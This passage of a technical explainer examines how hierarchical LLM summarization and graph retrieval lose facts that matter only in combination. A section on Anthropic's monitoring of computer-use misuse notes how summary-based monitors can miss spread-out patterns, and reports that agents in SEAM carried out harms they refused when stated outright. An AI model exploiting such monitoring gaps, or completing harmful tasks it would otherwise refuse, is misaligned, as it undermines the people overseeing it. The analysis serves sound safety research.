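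The aggregator can combine the facts and rationales when an answer depends on several chunks, and use the confidence scores to help choose between answers when chunks support different ones.

Confidence scores are hard to compare if one reader's 4 is another reader's 2, so Zhou and colleagues put the same scored examples in every prompt. One example text describes Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0. Zhou and colleagues call this calibration, but it only encourages readers to use a common scale. Calibration in forecasting is stricter and requires that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

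### What the fields contributed

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a set of tests on long texts. With Llama 3 70B, the system averaged 68.66 out of 100. LongAgent, an earlier system in which chunk readers send answers to a leader, averaged 53.81 with the same model.

They also ran the system without the scoring examples, and then without the examples or the record format.

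| Version | Retrieval | English-language tasks | Debugging code | Finding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.56 | 41.23 | 62.94 | 91.43 |
| No scoring examples | 96.00 | 39.18 | 58.12 | 90.00 |
| No scoring examples or record format | 97.14 | 25.93 | 46.45 | 56.00 |

Removing both the record format and the examples cut the English-language average by 15.30 points, while removing the examples alone cut it by about 2, so most of the benefit came from the record format. But the experiment didn't test the record's fields separately. Filling in a rationale makes a model reason before it answers, which could help even if no additional facts reach the aggregator. In *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought* (2026), three models did better on eight text tasks when prompted to lay out the text's structure first.

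InfiniteBench doesn't isolate facts that are decisive only in combination either. Three of the nine tasks are to find a single value hidden in a long text. For the others, Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether one chunk was enough to answer, or whether the model would succeed with only the passages it needed. The system's biggest gains over LongAgent were in debugging code, summarizing and looking up values. LongAgent scored slightly higher, 35.41 to 34.70, on open-ended questions in English, which are more likely to need several passages.

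### The "NO INFORMATION" rule

A chunk reader in this system can also output "NO INFORMATION" if it classifies its chunk as irrelevant to the question, and the later stages then ignore that chunk.

This rule brings back the original problem in the freezer archive. None of the reports in chunk 2 mentions a recall or a fault, so the chunk's reader writes "NO INFORMATION" and batch 41's location is lost. The reader of chunk 27 writes the same and loses the product sheet, so at most the outage remains.

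Zhou and colleagues' rule works only if a reader can judge relevance from its own chunk. If one chunk in 30 contains the answer, ignoring the other 29 is correct, because irrelevant material takes extra compute and can distract the aggregator. In the freezer case, a reader can't judge relevance from its own chunk, so the rule doesn't work.

The confidence field could cause the location to be lost even if the reader of chunk 2 kept it. The report clearly states that batch 41 was in freezer 3, but it gives almost no support for any answer about a recall, so the record would get a low score. An aggregator that favours high scores might then ignore a fact that is certain. Scoring each fact separately from the answer would avoid this.

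*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well passages shortened for one question could still answer others. For short passages with several questions each, a model kept the quarter of the sentences that seemed most necessary for one question. Its accuracy on that question was about 11 points higher than after random deletion, but its accuracy on the other questions was no better on average. When another question depended on entirely different sentences, accuracy was 2.9 points lower than after random deletion.

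In the freezer archive, the contents of freezer 3 are a later question of this kind.

### What later systems changed

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ToM*, kept the four fields but dropped the "NO INFORMATION" option. They prompt for at least ten relevant details from each section and at least 20 at each merge. In their museum theft example, the reader of the first chunk answers "Unknown from evidence" but still passes on that someone drugged the guard's coffee and that the thief avoided the new motion sensors. The example doesn't test joint evidence, though, because the reader of the third chunk names the thief from that chunk alone, with a confidence of 9 out of 10.

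ToM also organizes the document as a tree. A small model arranges each chunk under headings, and the system groups sections on similar subjects, wherever they appear. It then merges records upward from the smallest sections. This can bring related facts together after fewer merges.

However, ToM can discard a chunk before the model fills in any records. With the published settings, it keeps only the seven chunks most similar to the question. A document of 190,000 tokens is about 24 chunks at the size Guo and colleagues used, so the model reads less than a third of it. A report about a power cut isn't very similar to a question about recalls, so the filter could discard it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can omit intermediate facts needed for multi-step reasoning, and suggest turning it off when accuracy matters more than cost.

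With GPT-4o, ToM got 85 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, compared with 72 for LongAgent. On MuSiQue, whose questions more often need several passages, the results across five models ranged from a 0.7-point lead for LongAgent to a 7.2-point lead for ToM. The two systems differ in many ways, so these results don't show how much the record format contributed.

In *BatchDAG*, Walia (2026) tested a system of the same name that analyzes company data, such as meeting transcripts, in several steps. Walia, who works at the company that runs the system, put 12 questions through two versions that differed only in whether they passed rows of labelled data or prose summaries from step to step.

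| Average per question | Labelled data | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| Share of entities covered | 77.6% | 73.7% |
| Model calls | 25.4 | 39.5 |
| Tokens | 69,000 | 80,000 |

The labelled data led to 27% fewer unsupported claims, but with only 12 questions the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.107). Coverage of entities, such as meetings and deals, is a closer measure of lost facts than unsupported claims are, and it differed by only four points. The comparison weakly favours structured records, but none of the questions isolated facts that are decisive only in combination.

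### A better record for the freezer case

A record for the hospital should describe what each report contains, whether or not it seems to bear on a recall. The three reports might become:

| Field | Report 12 | Report 140 | Report 266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Batch 41, vaccine | Freezer 3 | The vaccine |
| Event or state | In storage | Lost power | Spoils without power |
| Place | Freezer 3 | Freezer 3 | None given |
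| Date | All of March | 12 March | None given |
| Quantity | None given | Nine hours | More than six hours |
| Unresolved | Nothing | Contents not stated; staff closed the matter | Nothing |
| Source | Chunk 2, report 12 | Chunk 14, report 140 | Chunk 27, report 266 |

These records have no answer field, so a reader that can't answer the question has no reason to discard the facts. The "unresolved" field turns a gap in report 140 into a question that the aggregator can answer from another record. It also stops the aggregator from treating "staff closed the matter" as proof that someone checked the freezer's contents.

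The aggregator can now detect that freezer 3 appears twice and that the dates overlap. A program could also search for shared entries like these. *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which turns research papers into records with fixed fields, points out that such comparisons are awkward or impossible with free text.

Names and numbers have to be exact for this to work. Yao and colleagues tested LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting individual words. It did well on questions about ordinary passages, but on recorded customer-service sessions, where later steps needed exact order or product numbers, it had no detectable advantage over random deletion. A summarizing prompt in *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work on long tasks, instructs the model to copy figures, quotes and names exactly and state where each came from.

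The source field lets someone check a record against the original report, but it doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared summary formats for three models. One model's attribution score was 79 with the default summary and 95 with a source attached to each fact. But it scored 94 with a free-form summary that lacked attached sources, so the sources probably added little. Scores for grounding answers in the evidence rose by three points for that model and fell for the other two.

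Recording everything also takes space. At 40 tokens each, one record for each of the 300 reports would take 12,000 tokens, which a current model can easily read at once. But a real report may contain ten facts worth recording, and an archive may hold 10,000 reports, which would bring the total to 4 million tokens. The records would then need to be condensed too, and a model would again have to choose which facts to drop.

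### Do fixed fields only move the guess?

Whoever designs the fields has to guess which relationships will matter. Suppose batch 41 had spoiled because its driver's cooler was broken, and another report described the same driver's other ruined deliveries. The record above has no field for the driver, so the connection could be lost even if the readers filled in every other field carefully.

Existing systems have the same limitation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a prompt that requires an agent called Pi to write summaries with seven fixed sections, including goals, constraints and progress. These sections suit an agent in the middle of a task, but none is an obvious place for a batch's location. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) argues that tables with fixed columns suit lookups, but that open-ended questions need a structure the model works out from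 the document.

*You don't need long context* argues, from experiments with software agents, that the best summaries keep the facts needed for the remaining work. That makes sense when an agent has a good idea of its next steps, but a chunk reader doesn't know which facts later steps will need.

Still, some fields are much more likely than others to be useful later. Most events involve someone or something at some time and place, and many unforeseen questions depend on whether two reports concern the same thing. A designer who had never thought of a power cut would probably still include fields for where and when the hospital stored a batch.

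*Interpreting at Write Time* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Models summarized business dealings for an assistant that would later answer questions about finances, risk, relationships and competition. One instruction asked only for what happened, who was involved and which numbers came up. Another asked for everything relevant to any of the four subjects and allowed four times as much space. The first instruction led to better answers, which scored 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.34, mainly because they were more accurate.

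A neutral record also avoids committing to one interpretation. Sadowski and Chudziak give the example of a 15% discount, which can be read as lost margin, a precedent for future prices, a sign of trust or evidence of competition. A record of who gave whom the discount, and when, allows all four readings. However, the study used only ten questions, and a language model graded the answers. Four separate summaries, one for each subject, scored highest at 3.97, although they took up more space.

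Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern with prose. On later questions, general summaries by two models beat random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points. Summaries written for one known question were 2.9 points worse than random deletion for one model and not detectably better than it for the other. Much of a neutral record's benefit may therefore come from its neutrality rather than its fields.

Even with well-chosen fields, a structured record loses facts that don't fit within its length limit. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (Zhang, 2026) used pairs of invented histories that have the same answer at first but different answers after a later event. Two models kept structured records of at most 1,200 bytes, with instructions to preserve old versions, dependencies, expiry dates and cancellations. After the later event, one model answered 62 of 96 cases correctly using its records, compared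 with 95 using the full archive. The other answered 56 correctly using its records and 75 using the archive.

A program that selected records by fixed rules did better, with 96 and 82 correct, but part of its success depended on the items' names. In eight of the histories, the later event made a previously irrelevant item important, much as the outage does for batch 41's location. The program kept the necessary information in all eight, but in only 94 of 320 versions with the items renamed. After Zhang removed the program's dependence on names, it succeeded in only two of the original eight.

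## Can related facts be linked across chunks before they are dropped?

A structured record can preserve where the hospital stored batch 41, but the record helps only if someone compares it with the outage report before a later layer condenses both. One remedy is to group facts about the same thing before summarizing them.

### Linking the freezer reports

For the hospital, the method has five steps:

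1. **Extract.** A model reads each chunk and lists the entities in it, such as batches, freezers, products and people. It also lists what the chunk claims about each one and where the claim appears.
2. **Resolve names.** One report may say "freezer 3", another "F3" and a third "the tall freezer in the pharmacy". A model or program decides which names refer to the same thing.
3. **Index.** Each entity gets a list of the passages that mention it.
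4. **Gather.** A program collects those passages into a bundle, wherever they were in the archive.
5. **Summarize.** A model summarizes each bundle instead of each chunk.

The bundle for freezer 3 contains reports 12 and 140, so its summarizer can infer that batch 41 was in a freezer without power for nine hours. With the invented figures used earlier, this raises the probability that the batch spoiled from 0.3% to 33%, and few summarizers would leave that out. The product sheet, report 266, isn't in the bundle because it doesn't mention freezer 3. But if report 12 names the vaccine, a program can use that name to find report 266 and add the six-hour limit to the bundle.

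The model that reads chunk 2 no longer has to judge which facts matter. It can list the freezers the report mentions using only its own chunk, even though it still can't tell from that chunk whether the report bears on a recall.

Errors in resolving names can separate related reports or join unrelated ones. If the index treats "F3" and "freezer 3" as different freezers, it won't link the two reports. If it merges the pharmacy's freezer 3 with the blood bank's, the hospital may destroy good vaccine. A program also has to ignore very common entities or give them little weight. The hospital's own name, for example, would put all 300 reports in one bundle. In a vaccine archive, the vaccine itself may be one of these entities.

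### How existing systems build the links

Most systems of this kind extend retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for the passages most similar to a question and gives them to a model. Plain RAG scores each passage separately, so, like ToM's filter, it could miss the outage report.

GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, comes closest to the five steps. A model builds a graph by extracting entities and the relations between them. A program divides the graph into communities, or groups of entities with many links to each other, and a model writes a report on each community. Freezer 3 and batch 41 would probably belong to the same community, so one summarizer would have both facts. Reports on larger communities are more abstract, however, and can lose details as any upper layer can. GraphRAG's "local" search retrieves entities related to the question,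 along with reports on small communities, while its "global" search uses only the high-level reports.

HippoRAG2 keeps the original passages and ranks them using a graph of entities. It finds the entities that match a question, then simulates a random walk that starts from those entities, follows the graph's links, and often returns to where it started. The passages that the walk visits most rank highest, so a passage only a link or two from those entities can rank high even if it doesn't resemble the question.

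GraphReader, another 2024 system, sends an agent through the graph. A model first breaks each chunk into short facts and key terms. The agent picks terms that look useful for the question and reads the facts attached to them. If the facts seem promising, it opens the original chunk. It then moves on to neighbouring terms, taking notes as it goes. An agent that came across the outage could check what else mentions freezer 3.

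HippoRAG2 and GraphReader start from the question, which is a weakness here because the hospital's question doesn't name a freezer. A search that starts from "batch" could reach almost any part of the graph. GraphRAG writes its community reports before anyone asks a question, so it doesn't need a good starting point to bring the facts together.

RAPTOR groups chunks by similarity instead of by shared entities. It represents the meaning of each chunk as a list of numbers, clusters chunks with similar numbers, has a model summarize each cluster, and repeats the process with the summaries. A chunk can belong to several clusters, and a search can return original chunks as well as summaries. This could help with cumulative weak evidence, such as a character's growing resentment across a novel. It might do harm in the freezer archive, because stock records resemble each other and so do equipment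 faults. Reports 12 and 140 could then end up further apart than before.

Luo, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *DTCRS*, tried to correct this by breaking the question into smaller ones and clustering chunks around those. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, GPT-4o-mini answered 74.7% correctly with this system, 67.6% with RAPTOR and 62.8% with plain retrieval. For the hospital, the system would work only if one of the smaller questions was about what was in the freezers. Luo and colleagues also found that summary trees did not help with yes-or-no questions, or with questions whose answers appear word for word in the text, and could make the answers worse.

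### What controlled tests found

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems under the same conditions, including chunk size and the model that wrote the answers. The table gives percentage scores for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. Some MultiHop-RAG questions have no answer in the articles, and a system is right only if it recognizes this.

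| System | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG, overall | Comparisons | Questions about time | No answer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 60.0 | 67.0 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| RAPTOR | 61.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 61.7 | 69.0 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 45.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
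| Extracted facts only | 25.0 | 41.2 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 |

The best graph system beat plain retrieval by only about three points on each collection. Many HotpotQA questions need just one passage, so the average may understate the gain on questions that need two. On questions about time, linking or clustering added 15 to 23 points.

The systems that gained on those questions did worse on unanswerable ones. Global search recognized 19% of them as unanswerable, compared with 96% for plain retrieval. A model that receives many related summaries may be more likely to construct an answer from them, and at the hospital that could mean recalling batches without good reason. Better extraction didn't remove this problem. When Han and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini to build the graph for local search, a larger Llama model's overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but its accuracy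 on unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%.

The poor scores in the last row came partly from incomplete extraction. Only about 66% of the entities that answered HotpotQA questions appeared in the graph. If each of the three freezer facts independently had the same chance of appearing, all three would appear 28% of the time.

The original text therefore has to stay available. In *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses extracted entities and relations mainly to find passages. The model that writes the answer gets both the relations and the original text of the passages. When they removed the passages and kept the extracted facts, a model judging the answers preferred the version with the passages in 195 of 240 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues point out that short statements of a relation can leave out dates, conditions and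 negations. If the graph recorded that batch 41 was in freezer 3 but not when, it wouldn't show whether the batch was there on 12 March.

For larger collections, the same system saves money by extracting facts only from chunks that look informative. This filter judges one chunk at a time, so it could drop a page of routine stock records for the same reason a summarizer would. In a separate test on the small collection, answer quality declined as the system extracted facts from fewer chunks.

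*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. On three sets of multi-hop questions, the best of five graph systems beat plain retrieval by an average of 27 points. However, plain retrieval had to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph systems indexed only the passages supplied with the questions. Much of the gap may therefore come from the graph systems having less text to search.

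Comparisons among the graph systems are fairer, because they all used the supplied passages. With the search agent Search-o1, HippoRAG2 scored 43% on HotpotQA and 66% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions link Wikipedia pages, while RAPTOR scored about 30% on each. This fits the expectation that shared entities connect chained facts better than similar wording does. But the size of the advantage is uncertain. With another agent, the two systems tied on MuSiQue, and in Han and colleagues' tests they were less than two points apart.

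Links also help with some relations more than others. *Anchored Confabulation*, a 2026 paper, found that a graph helped when one entity connected two facts, but not when a question compared two things that plain retrieval could find separately. Its graph search followed links to a depth of two and failed more often on MuSiQue questions that needed three or four steps. The freezer reports need two links, one through the freezer and one through the vaccine, so a search like this might miss a slightly longer chain.

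Bringing the facts together doesn't ensure that a model will use them. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) separately scores the questions whose retrieved text contains the answer, to distinguish poor reasoning from poor retrieval. Prompting models to reason in the form of a database query raised accuracy by up to 14.2 points, with no change to retrieval.

All these results are weak evidence about the freezer case. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) criticizes multi-hop tests for mostly asking for a few separate facts, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. These questions name the company, which gives a search a starting point.

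### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known success in linking separate facts came in 1986, decades before language models, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much, which cuts off the blood supply and causes pain and numbness.

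Swanson noticed that two groups of medical articles fitted together. One group reported what happens when people eat fish oil:

- Their blood becomes less viscous, so it flows more easily.
- Their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stick together less.
- Their blood vessels constrict less readily.

The other group reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily, and vessels that constrict too much. Fish oil therefore looked like a possible treatment, but researchers on the two subjects rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no article that made the connection.

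The fact that fish oil lowers blood viscosity can be connected to Raynaud's syndrome only by someone who also knows that viscosity is high in those patients. Neither group of articles names the other's subject, so a program that matched only "fish oil" with "Raynaud's" would have found nothing. The link comes from three terms that both groups use, including blood viscosity. The hypothesis would have survived the loss of one or two of these, whereas the freezer case needs every fact.

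In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a controlled trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease tolerate cold for longer before an attack began. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. The trial supports Swanson's hypothesis, but it was small, and it doesn't establish how often such links turn out to be true. Many medical subjects share terms such as "blood pressure", and most of those overlaps don't lead to a treatment.

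Unlike an aggregator, Swanson also had access to the original articles, which libraries had kept and indexed, so the details about viscosity were still there when he looked. If someone had condensed the fish oil research into a page for heart specialists and discarded the rest, those details might have been lost.

### Grouping by user

Sometimes the link between chunks is already recorded. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described how Anthropic monitors customers who let its model Claude operate a computer. Some misuse can't be detected from any single interaction. A person who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks.

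The system first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. Each summary has fixed sections for the user's intent, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used. A model then receives up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern and possible harms. It cites typical interactions so that staff can check them.

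Grouping by user works well because every interaction comes with an account, so nobody has to extract or resolve a name. A click farm can also still be detected after summaries lose most of the clicks. If they preserved only 30% of 400 fraudulent clicks, 120 would remain, still a suspicious number. By contrast, batch 41's location appears only once, so one omission could lose it. Grouping by user would be less likely to catch someone who spread the clicks over 400 accounts, although another Anthropic system, Clio, looks for patterns across users.

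Staff compared the summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the summaries, rarely left out anything that looked important in a single interaction, but not that it kept details that matter only in combination. Suppose a summary mentions that the user asked Claude to click an advertisement but omits the advertisement's address. A rater who sees only that interaction would probably call the summary complete. But if 300 other interactions involved the same advertisement, the address connects them, and raters could call every summary complete even though all of them omitted it.

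Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the grouped reports is "harder to measure". Reviewers read a report first and, if they agreed that it suggested misuse, checked the cited interactions and a random sample. They found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure mostly tests the patterns that a report mentions. If the first layer has removed a pattern, reviewers have no reason to look for it and could easily miss the failure. A better test would plant groups of interactions that are harmful only in combination, along with harmless groups whose interactions look the same individually, and check whether the final reports differ.

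Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tried Anthropic's method on their own benchmark, CUAHarm, which includes 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs. Monitoring models that could read an agent's actions and reasoning detected an average of 77% of these tasks. Summarizing each step and then combining the summaries improved detection by up to 13%. If that means percentage points, it is about seven more of the 52 tasks. The published comparison covers one agent and two monitors, and the newer monitor gained more.

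CUAHarm measures only how many malicious tasks a monitor catches. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, so some of the gain could come from flagging tasks more readily. The benchmark also doesn't isolate joint evidence, because a single command often makes the harm clear. All the steps come from one task, so the monitor doesn't have to work out which ones belong together.

*SEAM* (2026) has a more suitable design. In its tasks, the harm appears only when an agent combines information from several screens; the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own. Each task also has a matched harmless version. Across 11 models, agents often carried out harms that they refused when the harms were stated outright. They failed mainly because they did not act on what they had recognized. A monitor whose only job is to judge might avoid this problem, but SEAM tests the agents themselves.

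### The cost of building links and checking them

Building a graph takes many more model calls than plain retrieval because a model has to read and annotate every chunk in advance. With GPT-4o-mini, Fan and colleagues paid $2.85 per million tokens of text for HippoRAG2, $6.38 for RAPTOR and $13.19 for GraphRAG. LinearRAG had no model fees because it finds entities without a language model. At these prices, a GraphRAG index of 10,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $130, much less than a hospital would probably lose on a spoiled batch of vaccine.

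The time and tokens matter more for collections that are large or change daily. In Han and colleagues' tests, building an index took a little over two minutes for plain retrieval and about an hour and a half for GraphRAG. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long texts, HippoRAG2 used 221 million tokens in total, compared with 33 million for plain retrieval. HippoRAG2 correctly answered more of the questions about several documents (40.3%, compared with 35.1% for plain retrieval) but fewer of those about one document (33.8%, compared with 37.5%).

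False leads can cost more than the index. If a review retains 10,000 facts, they form

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 50 million pairs

If a program compares every pair among 10,000 facts and only one unrelated pair in a million looks like a match by chance, it still produces about 50 false leads. If the archive contains one real connection and the program finds it, about 2% of its leads are right. One person could check all 51 in a day or two. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of facts, so 100,000 facts would produce about 5,000 false leads at the same rate. The freezer case depends on three facts, and 10,000 facts form about 167 billion groups of three, which would produce about 167,000 false leads at the same rate.

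Comparing only facts that share an entity makes the search far smaller. Suppose the 10,000 facts concern 2,000 entities, with five facts about each. Each entity then has ten pairs, so the program has to compare 20,000 pairs instead of 50 million. A single entity with 1,000 facts would add half a million pairs, which is another reason to limit the most common entities. The error rate per pair would probably rise, since two facts about the same freezer are more likely to look related than two facts chosen at random. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) warns that connected passages don't necessarily support an answer. For example, most of what a hospital writes about freezer 3 has nothing to do with the outage.

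This shortcut misses facts that have no name in common. If report 140 recorded only that the basement had lost power, an index would connect it with batch 41 only if another document showed that freezer 3 was in the basement. The auditor's eight signs of fraud might involve eight suppliers with no person, address or account in common. A program could look for similar behaviour instead of shared names, but it would again have to compare 50 million pairs.

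## Should weak signals be kept, and at what cost?

An index of names can't connect the auditor's eight signs of fraud if they involve eight unrelated suppliers. Each sign, though weak, then has to reach the aggregator on its own.

Applying a relevance threshold in each chunk prevents weak signs from being combined. If eight readers each find one sign of fraud, but are told to report only what makes fraud likely, none of them reports it. One sign raises the probability of fraud only to about 2%. The aggregator's estimate therefore stays near 1%, although all eight signs together would justify 72%.

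Readers can avoid this loss by reporting how strong each signal is instead of giving a verdict, since "twice as likely if there is fraud" takes hardly more space than "no evidence of fraud". But errors in the same direction compound. If all eight readers wrote "1.5 times" instead of "twice", the aggregator would calculate a 21% chance of fraud, and if they all wrote "three times", it would calculate over 98%. Shared scoring examples, like those in LLM×MapReduce, wouldn't correct an error that every reader makes.

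### Thirty-three trials of one drug

Medical researchers have the same problem when a treatment has a modest effect and each trial is small. They deal with it through meta-analysis, which pools the numbers from many trials. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) repeated the pooling with each added trial. One treatment they studied was streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug given intravenously after a heart attack. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988.

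The pooled result became statistically significant in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The odds of dying with the drug were 0.74 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). An interval entirely below 1 is the usual standard for concluding that a drug saves lives. The next 25 trials enrolled another 34,542 patients and did little except narrow the interval.

The first eight trials averaged about 300 patients, and most trials of that size would have been inconclusive alone. By a rough calculation from the pooled interval, a trial of average size that found exactly the pooled effect would have had an interval from about 0.4 to 1.4, which allows for anything from a large benefit to considerable harm. Even if the drug worked that well, such a trial would have had only about a 15% chance of a significant result. If eight reviewers had each read one such trial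 and given a verdict, about seven would have reported no significant effect. Anyone who counted the verdicts would probably have rejected the drug.

Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, point out that the combined trials showed a highly significant effect from clot-dissolving treatment by 1977, but the treatment wasn't widely recommended until ten years later, after two very large trials had confirmed the effect. Doctors had some reason to wait, because the early trials varied in quality.

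Egger and Davey Smith's caution made sense for the treatment their article was about, intravenous magnesium. Pooled small trials had made it look effective after a heart attack, but a much larger trial had not. One likely reason for such reversals is that small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. The pool is then biased, and adding more trials selected the same way makes the wrong answer look more certain.

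A layered review has the same bias if readers report signs of fraud but not their absence. Suppose the auditor's readers check for 40 possible signs, each of which appears in 40% of fraudulent companies and 20% of honest ones. An honest company will show eight of them on average. If the aggregator receives only those eight, it will again calculate a 72% chance of fraud. But the 32 missing signs are evidence too. Each is 0.75 times as likely to be missing from a fraudulent company as from an honest one, and including them brings the probability down to about 0.03%. A list of weak signals is therefore misleading unless the aggregator also knows what the readers looked for and didn't find.

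### Four rules for what to keep

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. If readers report every fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or more, they will report all eight signs of fraud. In the freezer archive, they would also report the outage, which passes easily, and the spoilage time, which roughly triples the probability that batch 41 spoiled. They would still omit the batch's location and the clerk's order form. Each has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so no strength score can distinguish it from a staff rota, and a threshold low enough to keep it would keep the whole archive.

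Under a quota, the reader of each chunk passes on a fixed number of facts, say five, however unimportant they seem. This stops one dramatic chunk from taking all the space, and it works for weak evidence scattered thinly across an archive. It works badly if all eight signs of fraud are in one chunk, because the five that survive raise the probability only to 24%. A quota also doesn't help the reader choose among routine facts. If each chunk has 50 of them and its reader picks five at random, each fact has a 10% chance of surviving, and two matching facts in different chunks have a 1% chance of both surviving.

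Readers could instead keep a separate list of facts that are unusual or that nothing in the chunk explains. This suits chained facts when at least one is striking. The nine-hour outage would go on the list, possibly with the question of what the freezer held, but the batch's location wouldn't. Matching facts would go on the list only when one has a rare value, such as an order for a type that customers seldom want.

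The fourth rule is to save a random sample of what the readers discard. The sample can reveal weak evidence that occurs many times. Suppose readers discard 10,000 facts about a company, and small irregularities make up 4% of them if the company is fraudulent and 2% if it is honest. A sample of 500 would contain about 20 irregularities in the first case and 10 in the second, a large enough difference to justify a closer look. However, a sample is unlikely to preserve any particular fact. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including batch 41's location, and whoever reads the sample has to know about the outage to see why the location matters.

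| Rule | Cumulative weak evidence | Chained facts | Matching facts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Keeps it, if each sign is above the threshold | Keeps the outage and spoilage time, but not the location | Drops them | Many more facts to read and weigh |
| Quota per chunk | Keeps it when the signs are spread out | Keeps the facts that stand out in their chunk | Keeps them only by luck | Space for chunks with nothing useful |
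| List of unusual facts | Keeps only signs that look odd | Keeps the outage, which can prompt a question | Keeps rare readings only | Readers disagree about what is odd |
| Random sample of discards | Reveals it when signs are numerous | Keeps them only by luck | Keeps them only by luck | Most of the sample is useless |

None of the four reliably protects matching facts. A neutral record of names, places and quantities does more for them.

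### A test of retention rules

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) compared several rules directly in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. They had groups of four agents discuss a decision, then passed limited notes from the discussion to a separate model. Like an aggregator, that model had to decide from the notes alone.

Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had stated worked well on HiddenBench. In scripted discussions where agents stated everything they knew, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered correctly 88% of the time using notes that kept these facts and were limited to 60% of the full length. It answered correctly 42% of the time with randomly chosen facts and 51% with a prose summary. But HiddenBench always gives the useful facts to single agents and the misleading ones to everybody, so the test couldn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping rare facts and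 how much from dropping common ones.

Imel and colleagues therefore built CrossProfile, which has 60 decisions with three options and 12 facts each. Five facts support the right option, three are decoys (true facts that favour a particular rival), and four are irrelevant. In one decision, a hospital chooses a supplier of scanners. One decoy is that a rival's scanners passed every safety inspection, and one supporting fact is that the same rival took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Each kind of fact is either known to all four agents or divided among them so that only one agent has each fact. This gives eight identically worded versions of each decision, or 480 tasks in total.

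The table gives Qwen's accuracy with notes limited to 60% of the full length. In the last two columns, each irrelevant fact is private, meaning only one agent has it.

| What the notes contained | Average of all versions | Support private, decoys shared | Support shared, decoys private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that the fewest agents stated | 64.0% | 96.7% | 22.2% |
| Relevant facts first | 72.6% | 74.4% | 67.2% |
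| Facts mentioned earliest | 61.0% | 26.1% | 96.1% |
| Random facts | 64.5% | 53.9% | 76.1% |
| Prose summary | 72.0% | 56.1% | 91.1% |
| All facts, with no limit | 73.1% | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Nothing | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

Choosing the rarest facts was no better on average than choosing at random. It did very well when the rare facts were the supporting ones and very badly when they were the decoys. Llama 3.1 8B and two DeepSeek models showed the same reversal.

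Choosing relevant facts first did best on average among the limited notes for both small models. But when only the decoys were shared, it scored below the rarest-first rule, by 22 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama. Better judgment of relevance didn't close the gap, which was 23 points for Qwen and 31 for Llama when Imel and colleagues used their own labels to mark the relevant facts perfectly.

They count this as a failure of relevance, since decoys are relevant too. But a decoy is a true fact about something the hospital cares about, so an honest summary ought to include it. In that version of the task, the rarest-first notes contained about five supporting facts and almost no decoys, which made the case for the right option look stronger than it was. The relevant-first notes kept 4.4 supporting facts and 1.9 decoys, close to the real balance of five supporting facts to three decoys. The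 rarest-first rule did better because it left out the counterevidence, and a reviewer who doesn't already know the answer can't count on the omitted facts being the ones that favor the wrong option.

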